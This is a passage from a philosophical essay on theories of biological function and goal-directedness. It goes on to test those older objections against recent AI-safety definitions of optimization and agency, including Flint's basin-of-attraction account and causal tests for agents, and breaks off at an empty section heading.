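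In 1994 Godfrey-Smith proposed a "modern history" theory, in which a trait's functions are only those effects that explain why natural selection has maintained it in the recent past. On this theory, the appendix has lost its old function. Some researchers now think it helps the immune system. If selection has recently maintained it for that reason, it has gained a new function.

Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, points out that selection may not have acted on a useful trait recently, because selection needs variation and sometimes there is none. Suppose the finches on two islands have identical beaks and use them to crack the same seeds. On one island, a finch with a weak beak hatches every few years and starves. On the other, no such finch has hatched for a very long time. According to the modern history theory, cracking seeds is the beak's function on the first island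 but not on the second, even though the finches on both islands use their beaks in the same way.

This problem is probably rare for complex organs, because harmful mutations keep arising and selection keeps removing them. But it would be strange if a beak's function depended on whether a few finches were born with harmful mutations. Schwartz instead asks whether the trait has continued to be *useful*, whether or not it has recently had competing variants. This test gives the same answer on both islands and still excludes the old function of the appendix.

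### A heart that cannot pump

The best argument for a historical theory is that it allows for malfunction. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, which is why we call it diseased. A stone can't pump blood either, but it isn't malfunctioning. Tugby requires any theory of function to distinguish a thing that malfunctions from one that has no function at all.

Theories based only on what a part can do now have difficulty with this distinction. Millikan quotes Cummins as writing that anything that functions as a pump "must be capable of pumping". She argues that defenders of such theories can't count a failed heart as a heart just because it resembles hearts that work. A piece of driftwood can look just like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on an entirely new principle is still a can opener even if it resembles no earlier one and doesn't work.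 A function also can't be whatever most members of a type achieve, because most of an animal's mating displays may fail to attract a mate.

The historical theory avoids the difficulty by holding that a heart's past determines its function, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. Garson notes that other familiar properties are also historical. A rock is igneous because it formed from molten material, whatever it is like now.

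The historical theory can also help with the cat at the empty mousehole. If selection favored waiting at holes because it got earlier cats a meal, then waiting still has the function of catching prey when the hole is empty. But that function may not be this cat's goal, just as the plankton's response to light may have the function of escaping predators even if escape isn't the plankton's goal.

### The accidental double

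Millikan herself states the most famous objection to her theory. Suppose scattered molecules happen to form an exact double of you. Its heart pumps and its eyes guide it around the room. But nothing about you caused it to be as it is, so it is not a copy of you, and none of its parts has the kind of history her definition requires. By that definition, its heart has no function. Boorse had made the same objection by imagining a species of lions that came into existence by accident.

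Millikan accepts this result and compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has the color of gold but isn't gold. Likewise, she thinks, complexity and useful behavior are only signs of purpose. They are reliable signs in the actual world, because nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever arisen without a history of selection. She is offering a *theoretical* definition, like the chemist's definition of water as H₂O, so an imaginary counterexample doesn't refute it.

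The comparison with gold is weaker than it looks, because a chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by its chemical makeup, but no test of the double's heart could tell it from yours. A sister would be a better comparison for Millikan. An exact double of your sister would not be your sister, because being your sister depends on sharing parents with you.

That makes Millikan's position coherent, but it still has an awkward consequence. She holds that no part of the double could be defective, because nothing in its past sets a standard for its parts. Yet if the double's heart went into a dangerous rhythm, a cardiologist would give it the same treatment as you and would surely say that its heart was malfunctioning.

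In *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, Mitchell defends historical theories by arguing that rival theories based on a trait's present dispositions don't address why the trait is there, which is what historical theories are meant to explain. This is a good reply for anyone who wants functions to explain a part's presence. The double's heart is there by pure chance, so its pumping doesn't explain why it exists. But the cardiologist wants to know what the heart should be doing, which she can ask without caring how it got there.

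The same problem arises in a more realistic form whenever a useful trait first appears. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini give the example of a bacterium with a new mutation that lets it digest a new kind of sugar. The ability immediately helps the bacterium survive, but selection has not yet favored it, so on a selected-effects theory it has no function.

A defender can say that the ability starts as a lucky benefit and becomes a function only when it helps to explain its own spread. Bacteria can divide in less than an hour, so the delay may be short. Dong and Piccinini imagine another lucky benefit, a headache that sends someone out to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys his office. But they think functions have to be regular contributions. The headache helps only once, while the bacterium can use its new enzyme whenever it feeds, so the first bacterium's ability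 is harder to dismiss as mere luck.

They also object that a newly invented gadget has no history of selection. This objection works against a theory limited to natural selection, but Millikan's second condition covers the gadget, which gets its function from its maker's intentions.

### What Harvey knew

William Harvey described the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection, so he can't have meant that natural selection favored hearts for pumping. Boorse, Nagel and Wright himself all used this to argue against defining functions by natural selection. Wright added that such a definition would make it *logically* impossible for God to have given organs their functions, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a definition.

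For Millikan, what Harvey had in mind doesn't matter. Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what makes it a function, just as people talked about consumption long before anyone knew that it was mostly tuberculosis.

Neander thought it was a mistake to defend the theory by giving up conceptual analysis. She proposed to analyze the concept biologists use today, which need not be Harvey's. Her reply depends on a claim about usage, so it is vulnerable if many present-day physiologists also assign functions without thinking about evolution. Millikan's reply avoids this risk but has another. She concedes that scientists sometimes discover two things behind one word, as when they found that jade is two different minerals. "Function" could turn out the same way, with history behind some uses and present organization behind others.

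### Goals without functions, and functions without goals

Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel defined goal-directedness by how a system responds to changing circumstances, so on their theories the system's origin doesn't matter. Your accidental double would be goal-directed from its first moment. If it saw a train about to leave, it would run, and if someone closed the stairs, it would take the ramp. On the selected-effects theory, though, none of its parts would have a function. The torpedo that forms by accident would also have a goal, but its parts would have no functions.

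A part can also have a function without goal-directedness. A thermostat with a snapped metal strip no longer controls the room's temperature, so it isn't a goal-directed system, but the strip still has the function of measuring temperature. A zebra's stripes likewise have the function of deterring flies, although they don't adjust to changes in the flies.

Millikan would reject the first half of this contrast. She holds that the double has no purposes at all, and that feedback and flexible behavior are only evidence of purpose. Her view is much harder to believe about goals than about functions, because whether the double would take the ramp when running for the train does not depend on its past.

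Millikan identifies a weakness in theories based on what a system would do. A mouse tends to run away from cats, but not under water or just after swallowing cyanide, so such theories usually add "in normal conditions." Normal conditions can't just be the average ones. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, and the remaining mouse's main tendency "in normal conditions" would be to explode. Millikan instead defines normal conditions as those in which running away helped earlier mice survive. Someone who defines goals by a system's present organization needs another way to specify which conditions count.

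Some recent philosophers reverse the order of explanation and derive functions from goals. Nahas argues that a statement about a part's function explains why the part contributes to an activity that serves an agent's goal. On that view, the double's heart could have a function as soon as the double had goals, even without a past.

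## Can functions be defined without appeal to history?

If an exact double of you formed by accident, its heart would have no evolutionary history. Anyone who thinks this heart still has the function of pumping blood has to explain that function by what the heart does now. But the heart also makes noise and takes up space in the chest. Philosophers have distinguished functions from other effects by asking whether an effect contributes to a capacity of the whole system, to one of its goals, or to its upkeep.

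### Contributing to a capacity

A factory can build a car even though no single worker can. We explain this by listing the simpler tasks that each worker can do and the order in which they do them. Cummins called this the analytical strategy, and he thought that we attribute functions to things when we give such explanations. A worker may also hum or tell jokes, but his function on the line is the task that helps explain how the line produces cars.

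On Cummins's definition, a part has the function of doing F, relative to an explanation of what the whole system can do, if two things are true:

1. The part can do F in that system.
2. The explanation is a good one, and it relies partly on the part's ability to do F.

We explain the circulatory system's ability to carry food, oxygen and waste around the body partly by the heart's ability to pump. Pumping is therefore the heart's function relative to that explanation, which doesn't mention the heart's thumping. A different explanation might mention it, for example if a baby falls asleep on its mother's chest because of the steady beat. Cummins accepted that, in explaining a psychological tendency of this sort, we could naturally say that the heart functions as a noise-maker.

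This definition depends on neither history nor survival. Cummins imagined that flying stopped helping pigeons to maintain their species, or even began to harm them. He thought enabling flight would still be a function of their wings, because we would still need the wings to explain how pigeons fly.

The definition might seem to make functions too easy to find. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and together these sounds make up a "circulatory noise" whose tempo depends on the heart. This is true, but hardly anyone would conclude that setting the tempo is what the heart is for. Cummins answered that an analysis is more worthwhile to the extent that:

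1. the abilities of the parts are simpler than the ability of the whole,
2. they are different in kind from it, and
3. it takes a complex organization to get from one to the other.

The circulatory noise does badly because it is just a noise made of other noises. A machine that solves logic problems using parts that only store ones and zeros does well on all three criteria. These are differences of degree, and Cummins accepted that talking about functions also makes more sense in some cases than in others.

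Tumors also do well by these standards. Many tumors release chemicals that make blood vessels grow toward them, and the vessels bring the food they need to grow. A biologist can explain a tumor's growth by many such simpler processes, organized in a complex way. Releasing the chemicals is then a function, although it may kill the patient. In a thundercloud, colliding pieces of ice become electrically charged, and rising air carries the lighter ones to the top, which helps explain how the cloud produces lightning. By Cummins's definition, the lighter pieces can therefore have the function of carrying charge upward.

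A defender can accept the tumor example, because cancer researchers do talk about a molecule's function in a tumor without implying that it helps the patient. The cloud example is harder to accept, since meteorologists don't normally say that ice is there *for* carrying charge. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, report that the philosopher Carl Craver left the choice of the right capacity to background assumptions outside the theory. They object that this doesn't fit how either scientists or ordinary speakers assign functions.

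Cummins's definition also makes it hard to say that a part is malfunctioning, because a heart that can't pump doesn't meet the first condition. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* replies that the usual form of this objection is deeply flawed, and that calling a part dysfunctional can help explain what a system does. For example, a doctor who knows how a healthy circulation delivers oxygen can work out that a weak heart is making her patient breathless. But she is comparing the patient with a healthy person, and Cummins's definition doesn't specify whom to use as the standard. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that physiologists rely on a notion of normal function that Cummins's original definition doesn't provide.

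### Contributing to a goal

Nagel and Boorse limited functions to contributions to a goal. In Boorse's 1976 definition, which Nahas quotes, a part is performing the function of doing Z at a certain time if:

1. it belongs to a system that is directed at a goal,
2. it is doing Z at that time, and
3. its doing Z is making a causal contribution to the goal.

Boorse took his idea of a goal from Sommerhoff and held that organisms' goals are survival and reproduction. Pumping is the heart's function because it helps keep the body alive, while the heart's thumping normally makes no difference to either goal.

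This definition inherits any faults in the theory of goals behind it. If a ball in a bowl has the goal of reaching the bottom, the slope of the bowl has the function of returning it there. If a thermostat with a broken sensor has the goal of holding the room at 30 degrees, the broken sensor has the function of keeping the room too hot. Mossio and colleagues raise both objections, in general terms, to functions based on cybernetic goals. The cat at the empty mousehole is also a problem, because its pricked ears aren't contributing to a catch and so, by Boorse's definition, aren't performing that function.

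The philosophers John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter suggested in 1987 that a trait has a function if it tends to improve its owner's chances of survival. This excludes the ball, which isn't alive. But McLaughlin objected that almost any effect of a trait would improve those chances in some possible situation. Heart sounds, for instance, would do so if they helped a doctor with a stethoscope catch a disease early.

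Lucky accidents are another difficulty for Boorse. Suppose a Bible in a soldier's pocket stops a bullet. The Bible has contributed to his goal of staying alive, so by Boorse's definition it has performed the function of a shield. Boorse accepted this, and thought that if it happened thirteen times, stopping bullets would become *the* function of the Bible. In 1979 Frederick Adams tried to exclude such accidents by requiring a part to belong to the feedback loop that controls the system. This excludes the Bible, which plays no part in controlling the soldier's movements, but it also excludes his helmet, whose function is to protect him.

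Nahas defends a version on which the soldier's helmet has the function of protecting him and the Bible does not. He thinks only agents have goals of their own, and that organisms are agents because their activities fit together into a way of life. On his account, a thing has a function if an agent's goal explains the thing's part in what the agent is doing. The soldier is wearing a helmet because he wants to stay alive, and without one he might have held up a piece of metal instead, but he would have carried the Bible anyway.

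On this account, a function is always relative to some activity. A rock has the function of hammering while someone uses it to drive in nails, even though nobody designed it. A black heron's wings have one function in flight and another in fishing, when the bird spreads them over shallow water to make shade that attracts fish. Nahas can also explain what makes a helmet bad: it doesn't serve the soldier's goal of staying alive.

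It is less clear how this works for the heart, since nobody puts on a heart as a soldier puts on a helmet. Nahas suggests that an embryo's development is itself directed at goals, and that these goals explain the animal's traits. But the helmet example is convincing largely because the soldier would have looked for something else without a helmet. A human embryo whose heart fails to form doesn't grow another kind of pump. Nahas's account fits the beating of the heart better than its presence. When a woman runs for a train, her heart speeds up to supply her legs, so her goal helps explain why it beats faster.

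Nahas also gives up Nagel and Boorse's hope of defining goals by how a system behaves, and functions by those goals, without assuming that anything in nature has a purpose of its own. Nahas has to start with agents that already have purposes. Tugby, who also bases functions on goals, makes a similar concession, since he thinks goals are real properties that we can't reduce to anything simpler.

### Contributing to the system's own upkeep

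Jonas had pointed out that an animal, unlike a torpedo, must keep rebuilding itself. Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin later based accounts of function on systems that reproduce or maintain themselves. Mossio and colleagues made the idea more precise, arguing that a part has a function if it helps maintain a system that in turn maintains the part.

The central idea is *closure*, which means that the parts of a system depend on one another for their upkeep. In Mossio and Bich (2014), the parts in question are "constraints", things that channel a flow of matter or energy, as an artery channels blood. The heart illustrates how closure works:

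1. The heart pumps blood to the lungs, the liver and the rest of the body.
2. These organs need the blood to stay alive and keep working.
3. By working, they add oxygen and sugar to the blood and remove waste from it.
4. The heart muscle needs this oxygen and sugar to stay alive and keep beating.

Pumping is the heart's function because it helps maintain the organs that maintain the heart. The thumping sound is not its function, because the other organs would work just as well if the heart were silent.

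This account also gives a sense in which a heart is there because of what it does. Its pumping this morning is part of the reason there is still a living heart tonight. Larry Wright wanted functions to explain why a part is there, and on this account they do so within a single lifetime, without appeal to ancestors. The account also avoids Boorse's counterexample of the leaking hose, because the laser doesn't depend on the leak or do anything to maintain it.

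Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain how closure can set a standard for a part. The liver, lungs and blood vessels rely on the heart to pump at a suitable rate. If it stayed at its resting rate while the person was running, it would fail to do what the rest of the body needed.

This works as long as the body still relies on the heart. But suppose surgeons have left a patient's heart in place and a mechanical pump has taken over completely. The other organs no longer need the heart, so it seems to have lost its function rather than to be failing to perform it. Defenders could appeal to what hearts do in other people, but they would then have to say what makes this useless organ a heart. Millikan would answer that its history does.

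### The candle flame

A candle flame is the test case for this account because it also maintains itself. Its heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapor and burns, producing more heat. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air. If self-maintenance were enough for functions, the flame's heat would have the function of melting wax.

Mossio and colleagues therefore limit functions to systems that are also *differentiated*, meaning that distinct parts contribute in different ways. A body has a heart, lungs and a liver, while a flame seems to be a single process that keeps itself going.

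The candle as a whole is more complicated, though. The solid wax at the top forms a cup that holds the melted wax fueling the flame, which would otherwise run down the side. The flame drives a rising current of air that cools the outside of the candle and keeps the rim of the cup solid. The cup, the flame and the air current look like distinct parts that maintain one another.

A defender could reply that the cup sinks as the candle burns and nothing replaces the lost wax, whereas a body takes in food and rebuilds its organs. That difference is real, but a starving animal also lives for a while on what it has stored. A defender could instead refuse to count the cup and the air current as separate parts. Whether the candle has functions would then depend on how finely it is described, just as the result of Nagel's test for the ball depended on the choice of variables.

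### Offspring and tools

Reproductive organs raise a different problem. A salmon's testes do nothing to keep it alive, and it dies soon after using them, yet they clearly have a function. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) address this problem by counting parents and offspring as parts of one longer-lasting organization. The testes help produce a new salmon, which then grows its own testes.

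This completes the circle, but it also makes the account more historical. The testes that helped produce this salmon were its father's, so we have to look at an earlier generation to explain why this salmon has testes. The account still differs from a selected-effects theory because it doesn't require these testes to have done better than a competing kind.

Tools don't fit easily either. A knife doesn't help maintain a system that maintains the knife. Mossio and colleagues expected their approach to cover artifacts eventually, but left them for later work. A pacemaker shows how hard this could be. It helps keep a body alive, but the body doesn't build or repair it. We could enlarge the system to include the hospital that replaces the battery, but the hospital depends on power stations and taxpayers, and it isn't obvious where to stop.

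### From organs to habits

Barandiaran and Rama extend the account from organs to behavior. They compare a habit to a river that deepens the bed that guides it. Each time someone repeats an act, the nerve connections and muscles behind it tend to get stronger, which makes the act more likely next time. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person. But when many habits depend on one another, an act can be judged by whether it supports or damages the whole network.

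They treat a goal as a temporary pattern that organizes simpler acts and belongs to a network of other goals. Behavior is goal-directed, in their view, if it meets three requirements:

1. It begins in relation to the goal.
2. It compensates for disturbances or switches to another method.
3. It ends in a way that makes sense given the goal. The agent recognizes success and moves on, keeps trying, or gives up for a reason that fits its other goals.

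Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget studied in infants. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in place A, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches, but the infant reaches for A again. They count this as a mistake because the infant's habit of reaching for A no longer fits its goal of getting the toy, so they don't need to ask what reaching was for in the infant's ancestors.

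But a network of habits can harm the body that supports it. Smoking may help sustain a smoker's morning coffee, his breaks from work and his friendships with other smokers. It then has a function in the network even as it damages his lungs. Barandiaran and Rama can describe this conflict because they distinguish maintaining behavior from maintaining the body, but deciding whether he *should* smoke requires a reason to put one before the other.

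### Do the accounts compete?

The table compares these accounts with the selected-effects theory.

| Account | Accidental effects | Malfunction | New traits | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Excluded, because they don't explain why the trait spread or lasted | The part can't do what selection favored it for | No function until selection has acted | Covered only if makers' intentions count too |
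| Causal role | Excluded only if no worthwhile explanation relies on them | Needs a separate standard of what is normal | Function at once | Covered |
| Goal contribution | Boorse includes the Bible; Nahas excludes it | The part fails to serve the goal | Function once the trait serves a goal | Covered through the goals of users and makers, or of the machine itself |
| Organizational | Excluded if the system's upkeep doesn't depend on them | The part fails to do what the other parts rely on | Function once the trait helps maintain the system that maintains it | Not yet covered |

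The accounts largely answer different questions. Someone who asks why vertebrates have hearts wants to know about evolution, while someone who asks how blood gets around the body wants Cummins's kind of analysis. Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, treats her notion of function and Cummins's as distinct, and both as apparently useful in biology. Others want to combine them. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that functional analysis mainly explains what a system can do, but suggests adding a condition about a part's history. Mossio and colleagues think closure explains both what a part contributes now and why it is still there.

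The accounts do compete over malfunction, because they can disagree about the same heart. If your accidental double's heart went into a dangerous rhythm, an organizational theorist could say that it was malfunctioning, but Millikan could not. If a patient's heart has stopped and the body relies entirely on a mechanical pump, Millikan can say that the heart is failing to do its job, but the organizational theorist has trouble explaining why it still has a job. A doctor would probably call both hearts defective.

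## Which of the old objections apply to modern definitions of optimization?

Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence have recently asked what makes a physical process count as optimization, which is close to asking what makes a system goal-directed. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, gave a definition much like those of Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel. An optimizing system, in his sense, is one that:

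1. tends to move toward a small set of possible arrangements, the *target configuration set*,
2. does so from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and
3. keeps doing so when something perturbs it on the way.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It holds an estimate, *x*, and keeps replacing it according to the rule

new *x* = *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

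If *x* is 1, the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates rise slowly to about 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next one is 2.916, and the estimates fall to about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference.

The basin is smaller than Flint thought. He took it to be every number the computer can represent, but if someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program converges on −1.414, the other square root of two. If someone enters 30, the next estimates are about −78 and 1,800, and the program moves further and further from its target, like a badly adjusted feedback device. Tests like these can show that someone is wrong about how far a basin extends.

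### The older ideas in Flint's terms

Flint compares his definition with the work of several AI researchers and notes that mathematicians already study dynamical systems with attractors, which are nearly the same as what he defines. He doesn't cite Sommerhoff, Braithwaite, Nagel or the cyberneticists, and a resemblance to their work is not evidence that he drew on it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues do cite Wiener and Ashby in *Discovering Agents* (2022), and say that their definition can be read as an alternative to the cybernetic one or an elaboration of it.

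The comparisons in this table are not Flint's.

| Flint's term | Nearest older idea | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Basin of attraction | Plasticity | Braithwaite varied the conditions outside a system, but Flint counts the surroundings as part of the system |
| Continuing despite perturbation | Persistence | Nagel required one part to compensate for changes in another, but Flint requires only that the system still reach the target |
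| Target configuration set | Sommerhoff's focal condition | Sommerhoff required a response that matches the environment, but Flint doesn't separate the two |

Flint would treat the rat and the three doors as a single system, and each arrangement of the doors as a different starting point.

According to a critical review below Flint's essay, the third part of the definition is redundant, because a system that stays inside the basin after a perturbation must by definition still reach the target. This is correct, but the third part can still add something if we read it as requiring room for error along the way. That reading restores Nagel's distinction between plasticity and persistence. The tracking gun, for example, can't correct a shot it has already fired, so its basin includes many starting points but hardly any room for error along the way.

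Directive correlation is harder to translate. Flint's definition has no coenetic variable and no orthogonality requirement, because he doesn't divide a system into something that acts and something it acts on. He calls a system "dualistic" to the extent that we can make this division, as we can for a robot moving a vase but not for a growing tree. Without the division, he avoids the odd result that a pheasant is directed at the hunter's shot, since he would say only that the hunter, gun and pheasant together tend toward a hit. But we also can't use his definition to identify the hunter as the one aiming.

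### The ball, the bottle cap and the liver

The equilibrium objection applies in full, and Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimizing system. He compares it with a system that also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If a barrier is in the way, the ball alone stops against it, but the robot lifts the ball over. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees and that the system with the robot has more of it.

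Flint measures degree by how many ways we can disturb the system, and how strongly, before it stops reaching the target. This captures James's contrast between the filings and Romeo, but it doesn't give a single scale. Flint points out that the robot adds new weaknesses, since changing one bit of its memory might disable it, while no equally tiny change would stop the ball.

*Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, calls simple attractors "boring optimization". Most people are interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and a ball rolling downhill is neither. That may explain why we don't want to count the ball as optimizing, but what surprises people depends on what they already know.

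Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, raised a different problem of overcounting. He worried that programmers might create an optimizer without realizing it, and wanted a way to detect one by inspecting its code before running it. He argued against definitions on which a system optimizes any quantity that is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. A bottle cap keeps far more water in the bottle than would stay there without it, but Filan thought the cap was only a rigid object that an optimizer had designed. Similarly, his bank balance is much higher than it would be without his liver, because he couldn't earn money without one, but it would be absurd to say that his liver is optimizing the balance.

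Flint answers the objection about the bottle cap well. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. His answer about the liver is less satisfactory. He says that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is "the optimizer" may be like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. But we can identify the robot in the valley as the optimizer, so the question sometimes has an answer. Kenton and colleagues also object that Flint leaves open which part of a system is the agent.

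In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan noticed that the definitions he had criticized can also exclude real optimizers. Suppose one robot carries a ball to a shelf while another stands by to do it if the first breaks down. (The example is not his.) Removing the first robot would not change where the ball ends up, even though that robot carried it there. Flint's definition handles this case because it applies to both robots and the ball as one system, which the spare robot makes more robust.

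### A target that nothing reaches

Flint's definition overcomes the missing-goal objection in its original form, because a target is a set of possible arrangements and doesn't have to include anything that exists yet. He imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. When they start, there is no house for their behavior to be correlated with, but the chamber as a whole tends toward arrangements that contain one. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day.

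The objection also applies, in a different form, when the system never reaches its goal. If we seal a cat in a room with an empty mousehole, no mouse will ever appear, so the room has no tendency toward a caught mouse. We could reply that this room is outside the basin, but that a similar room with a mouse would be inside it. Like Woodfield, this reply replaces actual success with possible success. It doesn't help with the alchemist, who has no basin because no starting state leads to his goal.

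Flint's example of someone earning money raises a milder version of the problem. There is no highest bank balance, so the person never reaches a final state, and Flint describes the target as a continuous gradient. The review below his essay recommends scoring outcomes by how good they are instead of sorting them into targets and failures. This would cover the person earning money, but not the alchemist, because the alchemist's score would never rise.

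### Who draws the target?

Scheffler's objection that many goals fit the same behavior also applies, though Flint's definition excludes the most trivial goals. *Defining optimization* describes the worry that someone could claim any system was optimizing for the exact outcome it produced. Flint can reply that a slight disturbance would usually have led to a different exact outcome, so that outcome can't be a target. But this doesn't distinguish between outcomes that the system reaches despite the same disturbances. If the bottom of a valley is also its muddiest part, a robot that always gets the ball to the bottom also always gets it to the muddiest part.

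His idea of *retargetability* might help. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. If we found the part of the robot's memory that determines where it takes the ball, and it stored a height rather than a level of mud, we would have good evidence that the target is a height. But we would then be relying on a reference signal again, and it is difficult to say what a stored signal stands for.

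Whether a system counts as optimizing under Flint's definition also depends on how the describer chooses the target. Flint denies that billiard balls bouncing around a table are an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. But he allows a tree's target to include many different final shapes. If the balls' target likewise includes every arrangement in which they are all still, they reach it from almost any start, whatever we do to them on the way.

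Whether the target is small also depends on which states we count. When a ball comes to rest in a valley, its energy spreads among the atoms of the ground and the air, and there are vastly more ways for the atoms to share that energy than for the ball to keep it. So if we count the possible states of all the atoms, the ball's target takes up nearly all of its basin. The target is small only if we ignore the heat and count the ball's positions. Flint uses a similar argument to deny that the universe as a whole is an optimizing system.

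The result still isn't arbitrary, because once someone has chosen the variables and the target, experiments can show how large the basin is, as with the square-root program. A commenter on Filan's post went further and said that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't know how something works. Filan replied that he fully understands an algorithm for choosing among uncertain options, and it still seems to him to be optimizing.

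### Having a purpose

Jonas's distinction between having a purpose and serving one doesn't count against Flint's definition, because Flint doesn't claim to capture that distinction. He explicitly leaves open whether optimization requires an intention. He does say that a system "dies" when a disturbance pushes it out of its basin, but Jonas would reject the word, because a ball kicked out of a valley loses its tendency to roll to the bottom without being harmed.

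The distinction matters again when someone uses the definition to identify agents. Dovetail calls agents a special type of optimization process and says that, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, they are "trying" to make changes. The definition of an optimizing system can't capture that difference. The review below Flint's essay suggests that learning is what's missing, since an agent can bring about an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Perry also thought purpose required learning, but a creature that learns quickly could still serve someone else's purpose.

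### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently, and they look for agents by changing those effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks it as well as any agent could, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ice is slippery, so the mouse goes where it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

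0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, the two chances swap. They also swap if the cheese stays put and the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that has had time to learn about either change, and that wants the cheese, will choose left.

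The test can also distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues don't make the comparison, but the test resembles Adams and Dickinson's experiment with spoiled food, which also changed what an action was worth.

This test largely meets the equilibrium objection, because a ball rolls down the side of a bowl in the same way whatever happens to it at the bottom. But it also excludes the thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch on the cooler when the room is already cold. A homing torpedo with its steering reversed would likewise turn away from the ship.

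Kenton and colleagues reply that the thermostat counts as an agent if we include the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Such a program stops adapting once training is over, so the agent is the program together with its training. They see this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals. It also makes the definition depend on history again, so the torpedo that forms by accident wouldn't count, because it has no designers.

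A cat at an empty mousehole could pass the test, because it might learn to wait somewhere else if mice started coming out of another hole. The alchemist is a harder case. He would change his methods if someone persuaded him that the philosopher's stone came from mercury rather than lead, but persuasion changes only his beliefs. The formal test requires the experimenter to change the actual effects of the alchemist's actions, and no experimenter can make mercury produce the stone.

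Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher describes the mouse's choice and position but leaves out the cheese, their method will label the position as the goal. The method also can't determine whose goal it is. When a human and a robot share a goal, it classifies them as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake to fix in future work. This case would matter most to Jonas, because a robot that serves a person's purpose perfectly looks the same as one that has that purpose.

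### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. They compare two explanations of what a system has done. On one, it is an agent pursuing a goal, and on the other, it is a device following a rule about how to react to its surroundings. If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, then

probability of agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

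where *A* is how probable the observed behavior would be for an agent, and *D* is how probable it would be for a device.

They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid that had walls and four colored balloons. In one run, it went straight to the magenta balloon. An agent trying to reach one of the balloons would make those exact moves about once in 82,000 runs, and a device about once in 77 million, so the probability that the triangle was an agent was about 99.9 percent. When it ran in circles, that probability was less than one in a hundred million. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It also counted as one when it switched to another balloon halfway, as long as the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal. This helps answer Okasha's point that people often abandon their projects.

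The method correctly classifies a falling stone as not goal-directed. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, whereas physics predicts the curve directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two explanations are about equally simple.

The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, although someone might say the triangle wanted to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues think this description loses its appeal once we know the simple rule, "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But avoiding walls wasn't among the method's four goals, so the experiment didn't compare that goal with the rule. The multiple-goals objection therefore still applies, because the method can select only from goals that someone has listed. Kenton and colleagues add that the method uses only a system's actual behavior, so it might wrongly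 classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power, so an engineer and a sailor could calculate different probabilities for the same torpedo.

*Measuring goal-directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) also scores goals by how well we can predict behavior from them. It defines a decision as goal-directed toward an outcome to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it is the best way to get that outcome (quoted in Rajcic and Søgaard, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, 2025). A mouse that moves at random gets the lowest score for seeking cheese, and one that always makes the single best move gets the highest.

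Rajcic and Søgaard consider a case in which there is no cheese for the mouse to find. Every move is equally good, so a mouse that searches carefully gets the same score as one that wanders aimlessly. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that the score is zero whenever a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard think this makes the definition too permissive, because zero is also the highest score anything can get in that case. It seems more accurate to say that the definition can't be used to detect the goal. Either way, the old objection about the cat at the empty mousehole applies fully.

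They also revive the multiple-goals objection. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger, and we can always add more detail to the description of its goal. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a model fits a system. The conclusion is too strong. How well a given model fits a given mouse is objective, as with Lee and McShea's bacteria, but the score can't show that the researcher chose the right model.

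### Failing, and refusing to be diverted

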